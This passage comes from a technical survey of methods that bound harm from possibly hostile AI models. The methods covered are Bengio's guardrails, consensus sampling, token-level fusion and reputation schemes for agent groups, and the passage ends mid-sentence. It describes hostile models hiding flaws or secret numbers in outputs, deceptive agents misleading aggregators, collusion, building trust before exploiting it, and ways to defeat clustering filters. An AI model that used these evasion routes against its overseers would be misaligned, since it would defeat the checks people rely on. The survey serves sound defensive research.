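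Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of action to any agent and add a *guardrail* that can reject it. Their hypotheses are theories about the world, and each one gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail selects trusted theories in the same way as Cohen's imitator, but takes the *highest* probability of harm that any of them gives:

| | Weight | Probability of harm |
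|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 90% | 0.1% |
| Theory B | 9% | 1% |
| Theory C | 1% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | 0.58% |
| Highest, if the guardrail trusts all three | | 40% |
| Highest, if it trusts only A and B | | 1% |

A firm that tolerates a 2% risk would accept the action on the average, but reject it if the guardrail trusts C.

The bound follows from the result about the true hypothesis. If the true theory has prior weight w and α is below δ × w, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those the guardrail uses. The true probability of harm is then never higher than the guardrail's figure, for any action at any time. The theorem doesn't assume that events are independent or that circumstances stay the same. A hostile theory that gives every dangerous action a low probability of harm can't lower the guardrail's figure, because that figure is the highest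 estimate from any theory the guardrail uses.

Bengio and colleagues also prove two bounds that don't require a set of trusted theories. One multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ × w. This bound is often uninformative. If w and δ are both 1%, a theory with a weight of 0.1% and a 50% probability of harm raises the bound to 500%. The other bound is the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product. It holds after enough independent observations from a fixed source, but the theorem doesn't specify how many.

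The guardrail can also prevent some tampering with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody *records* harm. No evidence can distinguish them while the records are accurate, because their predictions are identical. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories in its plausible set until the first false record. It can therefore reject the first action that would falsify the records, provided that the first theory counts tampering as harm. The rules in the section on corrupted scores could only limit the damage after a model had misled its grader.

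### How cautious the guardrail is in practice

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose average rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a set threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

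Over 10,000 games for each setting, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so agents rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and agents often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

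The theorem gives no assurance in this game unless α is below 1/1,024, the prior weight of each theory, so it applies only at the cautious end of the range, where the guardrail is safe mainly because it allows so little. Even knowing the risk exactly doesn't prevent explosions if the firm accepts too much risk. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion and the guardrail allowed that, 93% of games would end in an explosion within 25 steps.

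The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is overcaution. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and one such theory is enough to block an action. A hostile theory that can't cause harm directly can therefore still make the agent useless. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter did in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent in that paper judges each plan by the worst outcome that its most plausible world-models predict, and sometimes lets the mentor act instead. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor.

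### Whether the predictor itself could be hostile

The harm bounds assume that the firm can calculate the weights exactly. In practice, it would probably train a neural network to estimate them, and the network might have goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

One proposal is to train a predictor only to match the Bayesian probabilities implied by a fixed set of data. The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it doesn't teach the predictor to prefer one outcome to another. The data also distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor treats people's stated goals as facts to explain rather than adopting them. A guardrail withholds any answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much.

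A predictor counts as dangerous if the risk of harm still rises above a set limit with the guardrail in place. The central theorem states that, at any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand.

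The proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem is only as strong as the case that C and R are small. For R, the paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share is that small almost entirely because the example does. If one mistaken belief about what is safe led to all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. For C, they argue that no training signal would steer training towards dangerous predictors, but they acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

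The result also covers only harm that requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones. One wrong approval would be enough to delete the firm's records, so the argument for a small R gives little reassurance there. The result doesn't settle the dispute over e/d either, because the theorem measures safety by the Bayesian probabilities. If they give too much weight to a hostile hypothesis, a perfectly trained predictor will do the same.

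### When none of the hypotheses is right

Nearly every guarantee in this section assumes realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. No other hypothesis can keep outperforming an exactly correct one, but a hostile hypothesis can keep outperforming one that is only approximately right.

Suppose the administrator always installs updates, and the agent has two equally weighted hypotheses. The honest one gives updates a 90% chance, and a hostile one that predicts the administrator more accurately gives them 99%. Each time the agent asks, the hostile hypothesis gains 10% relative to the honest one. If α is one in a million, the agent stops trusting the honest hypothesis after 145 questions. The hypotheses disagree enough to make the agent ask on 9% of decisions, so this takes about 1,600 decisions. From then on, the hostile hypothesis controls the agent, even though the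 honest one's predictions were never badly wrong. A smaller α only delays this, to 339 questions if α is 10⁻¹⁴.

Cohen considers realizability more plausible for imitation than for models of the whole world, because a computer can be larger than the person it imitates. Demski disagrees because, even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different settings each, the agent would have to run 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses to include an exact copy. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that the agent will rarely cause a bad event if the closest hypothesis rarely predicts it, but they have not proved this.

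In discussing guardrails, Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and observations are independent, weight moves to the theories that fit the data best. Those theories can still be wrong about harm, because two theories may predict ordinary events equally well but give completely different estimates of the harm from an action nobody has taken.

### The cost of running many models

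A firm can't run every possible hypothesis, so it would train several neural networks and act only when they agree. Running 100 networks takes about 100 times as much compute as running one. Demski estimates that if each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs give a high chance of at least one. If the runs are independent, that chance is 65%, and raising it to 99% takes 44 runs. If each run has only a 0.01% chance, reaching 99% takes about 46,000 runs.

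Here too, it is doubtful that models fail independently. Demski expects that a given training method will produce safe models almost every time or almost never, in which case extra runs add little. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Evan Hubinger argued that networks trained in the same way behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. Ordinary training also finds one model that fits the data well rather than ranking all the plausible ones, so it might never find the honest model. Kosoy suggested varying the starting conditions and adding noise during training to get a more diverse set of models. Cohen agreed that networks trained in this way might share errors, and claimed to have solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

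## Combining output distributions without a track record

Suppose the firm asks three models to write a program that it will run tonight. One of them is hostile and can hide a security flaw that no inspection would find, so neither scores nor a trusted supervisor can help. The firm can still compare the models' probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a program's tokens gives the model's probability for the whole program, even if another model wrote it.

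### Three ways to pool probabilities

The simplest rule is the *linear pool*, the ordinary average of the models' probabilities. The *geometric pool* multiplies them, takes the root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The *pointwise median* takes the middle probability for each output and rescales. Suppose only three programs are possible:

| | Clean program A | Clean program B | Flawed program |
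|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model 1 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Honest model 2 | 40% | 59.9% | 0.1% |
| Hostile model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.4% |
| Geometric pool | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pointwise median | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

Under the linear pool, a hostile model can add bad outputs in proportion to its share, here a third. Under the geometric pool, it can eliminate good ones, because a single zero makes the product zero. The flawed program is then the only one left, so it gets all the probability after rescaling. If the hostile model instead gives each clean program one chance in a billion, the flawed program still gets 89%.

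The geometric pool is well regarded in forecasting, where it suits honest experts. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) give the example of two experts who assign an event probabilities of 0.1% and 50%. The geometric pool gives about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. The lower figure is sensible if the first expert is *calibrated*, meaning that events given 0.1% happen 0.1% of the time, because a forecast that confident then reflects strong evidence. They show that without calibration, no way of learning the weights can guarantee low regret. An expert with at least half the weight can give the actual outcome a probability of e^(−T) on the first of T days. The pool then loses at least about T/2 that day, and it can never recover this loss relative to the other expert if that expert is perfect from then on.

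The median resists the hostile model because two of the three models are honest. Whatever the third reports, the middle value lies between the two honest ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound for any safe majority:

risk of the median ≤ (sum of the safe models' risks) / overlap

Risk is the probability of an unsafe output. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each one. Here the overlap is 40% + 39.9% + 0.1% = 80%, so the bound is 0.25%. If the overlap were only 1%, the bound would be 20%. The median is also hard to use in practice, because rescaling it requires a sum over every possible program, and nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently.

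### Consensus sampling line by line

Consensus sampling avoids that sum. The firm has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and chooses a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that every model gives to that output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these figures divided by the mean of all k.
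4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

With s = 2 in the example, the two lowest probabilities for program A are 0% and 40%, which average 20%. All three average 33.3%, so the firm accepts A 60% of the time when it comes up. The same is true of B. The flawed program comes up in a third of the rounds, but its two lowest probabilities are both 0.1%, so the firm accepts it only 0.3% of the times it comes up. Over five rounds, the firm gets a clean program 92% of the time, abstains 7.7% of the time and gets the flawed program 0.23% of the time.

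The parameter s determines how much agreement the rule requires. At s = k the acceptance probability is always 1, which gives the linear pool. At s = 1 the rule uses the lowest probability any model gives, much as Cohen's imitator did with its trusted hypotheses. The hostile model can then block both clean programs, leaving the firm able to accept only the flawed one, with a 0.1% chance per round. Without the limit on rounds, a firm that kept trying until it accepted a program would be certain to run the flawed one.

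### Why the risk is at most R times that of the safest models

In any round, the chance of drawing a particular output is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that mean, so

chance that one round returns the output = mean of its s lowest probabilities

Now take any group of s models. The s lowest probabilities can't add up to more than that group's probabilities for the same output. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, the chance that one round returns something unsafe is therefore at most the group's mean risk. This holds for every group of s models, including the safest one. There are at most R rounds, so

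risk ≤ R × (mean risk of the safest s models)

The proof works for any set of unsafe outputs, so the firm doesn't have to list them. It holds as long as the firm has not set s higher than the true number of safe models, even without overlap or a safe majority. It also assumes that the reported probabilities are genuine. The firm can check that a model's next-token probabilities add up to 100%, but Kalai and colleagues exclude an adversary that can misreport them.

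The bound is useful only for harms that safe models almost never cause. In a 2025 talk on his and his colleagues' work, Adam Kalai guessed that a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to make a model break its rules, might have a 5% chance of working on today's models. Ten times that is 50%, which is no protection. By contrast, a safe model would accidentally produce an output that encodes a secret 20-digit number only about once in 10²⁰ attempts, and ten times that rate is still negligible.

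### How much information can leak

A hostile model might use the output to leak a secret instead of causing direct harm. Kalai and colleagues prove that one response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond what the safe models would reveal.

The argument replaces the algorithm with an equivalent one, which draws R outputs from the safe models alone, then goes through them in order, accepting each with a probability that depends on what all the models report. The acceptance probabilities can be set so that every output has exactly the same chance as in the original algorithm. The hostile models generate none of these outputs and influence only which of the R outputs the firm gets, or whether it gets none. Describing this choice among R + 1 possibilities takes log₂(R + 1) bits.

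At R = 4 the limit is 2.3 bits per response. But it applies to each prompt separately, and a 20-digit number contains about 67 bits, so after 29 prompts the limit no longer rules out a leak of the whole number. It gives little assurance to a firm that sends the same models thousands of prompts. The risk bound adds up over prompts in the same way.

### How often the firm gets no answer

If each round has probability Z of returning an output, the firm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R after R rounds. The hostile models will try to make Z small.

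Take k = 3 and s = 2, and suppose the two safe models have an overlap of 0.2. For any output, the second-lowest of the three probabilities is at least as high as the lower of the two safe ones, because the hostile model can occupy only one place below it. Added up over all outputs, the second-lowest probabilities therefore come to at least 0.2. The mean of the two lowest is at least half the second-lowest, so Z is at least 0.1 and

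chance of abstaining ≤ 0.9^R

| Rounds (R) | Most abstention | Limit on risk, relative to the safe models | Limit on leakage per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 × | 1 bit |
| 10 | 35% | 10 × | 3.5 bits |
| 44 | 1% | 44 × | 5.5 bits |
| 132 | One in a million | 132 × | 7.1 bits |

In general, a safe majority guarantees that Z is at least the overlap divided by s. Without a majority, the risk bound still holds, but the hostile models can block every answer. The halving rule could find one honest model among 99 dishonest ones because each mistake exposed the models that made it. A single request provides no past mistakes to judge the models by, so a usable answer has to depend on how many of them are safe. The same limit applies to votes on finished answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that such votes reinforce an error once a majority of the models favours it.

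Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other rule must either abstain more often or have a higher worst-case multiple of the safe models' risk. For a rule that never abstains, the smallest possible multiple is 1/Z.

### Hidden numbers in images

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates them token by token. They wrote 30 prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow", and paired each with a made-up 20-digit credit card number. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images with the model. The third used the same model but hid the number in its choice of tokens. Its images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of them.

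With s = 2, the results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

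The 33% follows from the design, since one source in three always hid a number. Kalai and colleagues call the test "deliberately simple" and present it as a sanity check. For each draw, the hostile source assigned 100% probability to its own image and zero to every other image, so it was about as easy to detect as a source can be.

The two ordinary sources were also the same model with the same prompt, so their overlap was 100%. In that case Z is exactly ½, and the expected abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The measured rates match these within their margins of error, so the zero at R = 4 was partly luck. The experiment confirms that the algorithm behaves as proved when overlap is perfect, but it can't show how much different models would overlap.

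### Overlap on long texts

Two honest models can differ only in style and still have almost no overlap between their output distributions. Suppose that whenever two wordings are equally good, one model picks the first 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for a text with one such choice, about 4% for a text with 100 independent choices, and less than one in a billion for a text with 1,000.

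In real text, a model's choices depend on its earlier ones. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to continue with whatever convention a text has already adopted, which slows the decline in overlap. But they accept that overlap may still be exponentially small for long texts, and cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by identical methods. Overlap is much easier to achieve on short, constrained answers. On a yes-or-no question, for example, it depends only on how closely the two models' probabilities of answering "yes" match.

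In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran consensus sampling on language models. In one test, they trained two models to end every answer with a joke, but one began its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The sampler abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 attempts at each, because each model almost never wrote an answer the other might have written.

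Another test used one model trained on bad medical advice and three trained on good advice. The sampler received 80 medical requests and had up to 20 rounds to answer each. It answered two requests with s = 1 and 78 with s = 3, the true number of safe models, and one of those 78 answers was bad. The firm's guess about s can therefore greatly affect how often the sampler answers. The three safe models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, so this is a favourable case for overlap.

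Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. For example, several large models could each write short hints for one small, trusted model, which then writes the answers. The firm could also multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, capping the result at 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but raises the limit on risk by the same factor and allows another L bits to leak.

### A version that never abstains

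*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which always gives an answer. It runs the same R rounds with n models. If every round fails, it shortlists the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities the models gave it, and it returns the output with the largest total.

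The paper's main result is that the risk is at most n times the mean risk of the safe models, plus a negligible term. In the proof, the first R rounds contribute at most R times that mean risk, so the factor of n requires R to be no larger than n. The extra term is

(1 − Z)^R × (chance that the final step returns something unsafe)

The term (1 − Z)^R can stay close to 1, because Z can be arbitrarily small and R can't exceed the number of models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the term as negligible on the grounds that Z is positive and R can grow. With ten models and ten rounds, however, it is 35% if Z is 0.1 and 99% if Z is 0.001. Reducing it to one in a million takes 132 rounds at Z = 0.1, and therefore at least 132 models. At Z = 0.001, it takes about 13,800 rounds.

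A better proof could not remove this condition. Suppose three models each write a different program with near certainty, and two of the programs are safe. A rule that always returns one of the three programs must return one of them at least a third of the time. If that program comes from the hostile model, the risk is at least a third, although the safe models' risk is almost zero. The probabilities are the same whichever model is hostile, so the rule can't avoid this risk.

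The final step can make the method less safe than a plain mixture. Take three models, s = 2 and two rounds, which the paper's conditions allow. The honest models write varied programs with almost no overlap, and the hostile one always writes the same flawed program. Both rounds fail, and both rejected programs go on the shortlist. Since n − s is 1, the rule returns the shortlisted program with the highest probability under any single model. The hostile model gives its own program 100%, so the rule returns the flawed program whenever either round draws it, which happens 56% of the time. A plain mixture returns it 33% of the time.

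Cui and colleagues report that their method is about six times as safe as consensus sampling, based on the share of requests that ended with an answer from a safe model. By that measure, abstaining counts as a failure. The next table separates the outcomes, where the answers from hostile models are whatever remains:

| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model's answer | Hostile model's answer | Abstained | Reliable version: safe model's answer | Hostile model's answer |
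|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile minority | 20% | 8% | 72% | 83% | 17% |
| About half hostile | 16% | 12% | 73% | 81% | 19% |
| Hostile models collude | 1% | 16% | 83% | 68% | 32% |

The new method gives many more answers from safe models, but in two of the three settings it also returns about twice as many from hostile ones. Which method is better depends on whether a hostile answer harms the firm more than a missing one. Counting answers by their source is only a loose measure of harm, because consensus sampling may accept a harmless output that a hostile model wrote. The experiments simulated hostile models by altering the safe models' probabilities, so the results don't cover attacks designed for the final step.

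### Checking agreement token by token

Models that would never write the same page may still agree on most of its next words. Narang and colleagues therefore combine the models' probabilities for each token. Their simplest rule takes the lowest probability any model gives each token, then rescales these values so they sum to one. In the test with "Eagle:" and "Topaz:", where consensus sampling never answered, this rule kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and produced neither prefix. They then trained a new model on answers generated this way, so the firm needs to run only one model afterwards. The new model kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers.

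Rescaling brings back the weakness of the geometric pool. If the three programs in the first table were single tokens, their lowest probabilities would be 0%, 0% and 0.1%. Rescaling would raise the flawed program's 0.1% to 100%, so the rule would choose it every time. The sources in these experiments did not try to exploit this, and Narang and colleagues note that they have not tested sources that adapt to a known rule.

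A second rule starts from the original model that all the others were trained from. It changes a token's probability only if every trained model moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of their changes. One hostile model can't raise a bad token's probability by itself, though it can cancel useful changes. Even when three of the four models were trained on bad medical advice, the combined model gave bad advice in only three of 80 answers. The rule relies on the original model being safe.

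Combining models token by token also loses the bound on the whole text. If a rule lets each token be 1% more likely than under a safe model, a particular 1,000-token text can become about 21,000 times as likely. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) argues that the copyright method behind consensus sampling is ineffective when applied to each token separately, and proposes a rule that accounts for the text so far.

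*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) mixes a capable but risky model with a safe one, and restores a limit on the whole text by giving the text a budget. Each token uses some of the budget, depending on how far the mixture departs from the safe model, and unused budget carries over to later tokens. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models while staying nearly as fluent as the risky one. However, the firm must know which model is safe, whereas with consensus sampling it only has to know how many are.

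The budget also limits average divergence, so it only weakly guards against rare disasters. With a budget of 10 units (in natural logarithms), an output that the safe model produces once in 10²⁰ attempts could still appear up to 23% of the time. Consensus sampling with ten rounds would keep that probability below one in 10¹⁹.

Another approach protects against tampering with training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a method that splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. If the winner leads by at least 2c + 1 votes, changing c training examples can't alter the result, because each change affects one model and shifts the lead by at most two. A vote of 70 to 30 is therefore safe against 19 changed examples. The paper extends these guarantees to generated text, starting with single tokens.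 The guarantees help if an attacker can insert only a few examples, but not if a hostile supplier provides most of the data.

### Faults that the models share

These rules all treat agreement as evidence of safety, so they cannot remove a fault that enough models share. If all three of the firm's models insert the same flaw 20% of the time, consensus sampling has no basis for rejecting it. Narang and colleagues measured the effect with a rule that requires three of four models to support a token. The rule produced 1 bad answer out of 80 when one model was trained on bad medical advice, 13 when two were, and 36 when three were. One party can create the same problem by supplying several models under different names.

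The usual remedy for shared faults is to choose models from different developers, trained in different ways, although their errors may still be correlated. But these models tend to phrase things differently, which reduces overlap and makes the firm's sampler abstain. In each test where consensus sampling answered most requests, all the sources came from one original model. Such models are more likely than unrelated ones to share a hidden fault.

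## Experiments on groups of language models with hostile members

Consensus sampling works only if the firm can see each model's probabilities. Many systems instead combine models by passing text between them. No theorem limits how much a persuasive lie can influence the model that reads it, so the evidence on these systems comes from experiments.

### One liar in a layered group

Wolf and colleagues tested the layered arrangement described earlier. They put three models in the first layer and three in the second, and a seventh, the aggregator, wrote the final response. The models were mainly WizardLM-2-8x22B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all released in 2024, and Llama 3.1 70B was usually the aggregator.

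One second-layer model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the group's AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 49.2% to 37.9% when it was instructed to argue against the answers it read. Llama 3.1 70B scores 38.1% alone, so a single deceptive model cancelled the whole benefit of using a group. Weaker deceptive models in the same position did less damage, with Llama 3.1 8B lowering the score by 7.0 points and Mixtral by 4.5. In a separate series of tests, the score fell from 48.3% with no deceptive models in the second layer to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three.

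One reading test used 500 hard, four-option multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator never saw the passages, so it depended completely on the other members. The honest members had the passage and the right answer, which they had to support without stating it. In the hardest version, each member saw only its own excerpt. With Mixtral as the aggregator, an honest group answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 37.9% for Mixtral alone. Accuracy fell to 44.3% when one second-layer member argued for a wrong answer and against the right one.

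That liar lowered accuracy by 48.5 points because the aggregator read all three second-layer answers together and often adopted the lie despite two honest arguments. If the aggregator had picked one of the three answers at random, the liar could have changed at most a third of the final answers. Missing information explains little of the loss, since accuracy rose by 45 points when the liar's answer was removed, along with the excerpt that only the liar had received.

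### Position and the size of the aggregator

The next table gives accuracy when every member except the aggregator sees the full passage. The aggregators are three sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Liars among the six advisors | 8B aggregator | 70B aggregator | 405B aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 | 72% | 88% | 92% |
| 3 | 23% | 39% | 43% |
| 4 | 13% | 29% | 34% |
| 6 | 4% | 8% | 8% |

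Increasing the aggregator's size from 8B to 70B parameters helped a good deal, but a further increase to 405B helped only a little. With three deceptive models in the group, even the largest aggregator did slightly worse than the 46% it scored without the passage. On AlpacaEval, a larger aggregator raised the group's score but did not reduce the damage from one deceptive model.

The effect of the liars depended on their position. With the 70B aggregator, three liars in the second layer left accuracy at 64%, while three in the first layer cut it to 23%. When the liars were in the first layer, every answer that reached the aggregator came from an honest model that had the passage and the right answer. But those models had also received three lies, and evidently included enough of them in their own arguments to mislead the aggregator. Liars in the second layer received three honest answers,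 which weakened their lies. When the researchers withheld those answers, second-layer liars did more damage than first-layer liars.

How the hostile member argued also mattered. Some members received a wrong answer in place of the right one and argued for it in good faith. One of these lowered the 70B aggregator's accuracy by one point, whereas one that also attacked the right answer lowered it by about ten.

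### Discarding the odd answer out

Wolf and colleagues tested several defences against a single deceptive model in the version of the reading test with split passages. The one that needs the least compute converts the three second-layer answers into vectors that represent their meaning, sorts these into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. Another defence runs the aggregator on each of the seven non-empty subsets of the three answers, clusters the results and keeps the larger cluster, which gave 80%. A majority vote over the same results reached only 61%, perhaps because four of the seven subsets include the deceptive model's answer. Showing the aggregator the clusters and leaving the decision to it gave 55%. On AlpacaEval, both methods that discard a cluster restored the original score of about 50%.

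Sorting three different answers into two clusters always leaves one answer alone, so the filter that uses the least compute discards an answer even when no model is lying. This helps if the discarded answer is the lie. But two colluding liars that wrote similar text would make the filter discard the honest answer, and a single liar could get one honest answer discarded by closely imitating the other. The liars in these tests had no instructions to exploit the filter, so the recovery to 82% is little evidence of how the filter would perform against a liar that knew about it.

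### Experts inside one network

Mixtral is itself a mixture of experts, the single-network design mentioned earlier. For each token, a small component called a router scores the eight "experts" in a layer, sends the token to the two with the highest scores and combines their outputs according to those scores. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to improve the whole network's predictions, and normally both are then frozen. An expert's score depends on the current token and its context, not on the expert's track record, so a bad output in deployment does not lower it. An expert also produces only an intermediate result, so an operator has no separate answer to mark right or wrong. If someone tampered with one expert so that it misbehaved on a rare phrase, the router would keep sending it the same tokens. Tampering during training could even make the router choose that expert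 whenever the phrase appears. Hedge's guarantee doesn't apply to such a network because nothing in it reduces an expert's weight after a loss.

### Four systems that learn whom to trust

Other researchers have kept something closer to a track record for each model in a group. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each member a single score and use the scores to combine the answers. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each agent keep its own assessment of the others and stop sending work to those it distrusts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, combine each model's history with a check of its current answer before the group votes. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, study competing agents and use the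 agents' records to decide which to remove.

| Experiment | Hostile members | Source of feedback | Behaviour of the hostile members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 3 of 5 (1 to 4 in some tests) | GPT-4o mini as judge | Added subtle errors, as instructed |
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 3 of 5, or 5 of 10 | A checking model for each agent | Lied, as instructed |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Half of 4 to 64 | Reports from other agents | Broke rules and filed false reports |
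| Zhang and colleagues | 3 of 10 | A small model trained to spot wrong answers | Colluded, behaved well first or adapted, depending on the test |

Ye and Steinhardt mainly used Qwen3-Next-80B, which is newer than the models in the layered group. Zhang and colleagues used versions of Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, and Li and colleagues used an unnamed commercial model. None of these experiments repeated the layered group's test, so they can't show whether a layered group of newer models would resist a liar better.

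### How the update rules differ from Hedge

Ebrahimi and colleagues start every member at 0.5 and update the scores after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + r × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 to 1 and measures how good the *group's* answer was. The contribution is the member's share of the responsibility for that answer. If the members don't talk, this share is the Shapley value, which averages how much the reward changes when the member's answer is added to each possible subset of the other members' answers. If they do talk, the judge reads the conversation and estimates the shares.

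The formula closely resembles Hedge, and multiplying by 1 + rx instead of e^(rx) makes little difference at low learning rates. The important difference is that Hedge scores each advisor on its own answer, while this formula uses a judge's division of responsibility for the group's answer. In one of the paper's examples, the group answered C when the right answer was D, and one member had argued for C throughout. The judge gave that member exactly a fifth of the responsibility, and its score stayed the same, evidently because the examples measure contributions relative to an equal share. Under Hedge with the same learning rate, about 0.1, it would have lost almost 10% of its weight. In the paper's other example, a member that had argued throughout for the group's wrong answer also kept its score.

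Hedge's proof would still bound how far the weighted average of these credits can fall below the best member's total, but this is a different quantity from the number of wrong answers the group gives. Also, in most of the tests a language model reads the scores and writes the final answer, so a member's influence need not be proportional to its score.

Li and colleagues' rule is closer to a running average. Each agent keeps two counts for every other agent, one for bad messages and one for good, both starting at 1. After each new message, it multiplies both counts by 0.9 and adds 1 to the matching count. It stops sending work to an agent once the bad count makes up 70% of the total.

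This rule excludes a new agent after two bad messages and an agent with a long perfect record after twelve. That is an advantage over Hedge, which lets an advisor accumulate trust without limit. But an agent that lies in every second message stays near 50% and is never excluded, so the rule can't guarantee low regret. The published algorithm also resets the counts for each question, and the exchange lasts at most five rounds by default. The experiment therefore tests how quickly a group detects a liar within one question, not what a hostile model could do with a reputation built over months.

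MiniRep's historical weight depends on a member's average scores. Leaving out the penalties for recent decline and suspicious behaviour, it is proportional to

(average correctness + 0.03)⁶ × (average quality + 0.03)³

where the checking model estimates correctness, and quality also reflects agreement with the other answers. A member that averages 0.60 on both has about 2.1 times the weight of one that averages 0.55, however long the record is. Hedge uses total losses, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the same difference would give the better member about 150 times the weight after 1,000 tasks. Under MiniRep, three slightly worse models that agree on a wrong answer can still outvote the better one after 10,000 tasks. No general regret bound is possible for such a rule.

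MiniRep does two things that Hedge does not. Before the group votes, it multiplies each weight by

e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

where the risk comes mostly from a second small model trained to recognise attacks. A member with an excellent history can therefore lose its influence on the very task where it starts to lie. MiniRep also limits copies. Three equally weighted members that run on the same underlying model get at most 1.11 times the weight of one. This deals with fake identities only if the operator knows which members share a model, and Zhang and colleagues assume that it does.

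Ye and Steinhardt's more robust mechanisms estimate an agent's reliability from its whole record and penalize each false report more heavily than the last. Hedge cuts an advisor's weight by the same factor for the tenth mistake as for the first, so an advisor can repeatedly build trust and then exploit it. With escalating penalties, an agent loses more each time it repeats this cycle. Regret bounds don't carry over to this setting, because the agents aren't advising anyone on a common decision, and removing one changes what the others do next.

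### Results under attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues gave three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) questions in mathematics, statistics and research. When three of a group's five members were hostile, telling the coordinating model the credibility scores improved accuracy in nearly every comparison, typically by 5 to 25 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the group of Qwen models rose from 65% to 75.5%.

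Simple majority voting did even better on GSM8K, although most of the members were hostile. Two honest members who agree can outvote three hostile ones whose wrong answers all differ, and hostile members occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion. On the multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy with credibility scores stayed within two percentage points of 31% whether one or four members were hostile. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so this stable accuracy is weak evidence of robustness.

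Li and colleagues report much larger effects on 153 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

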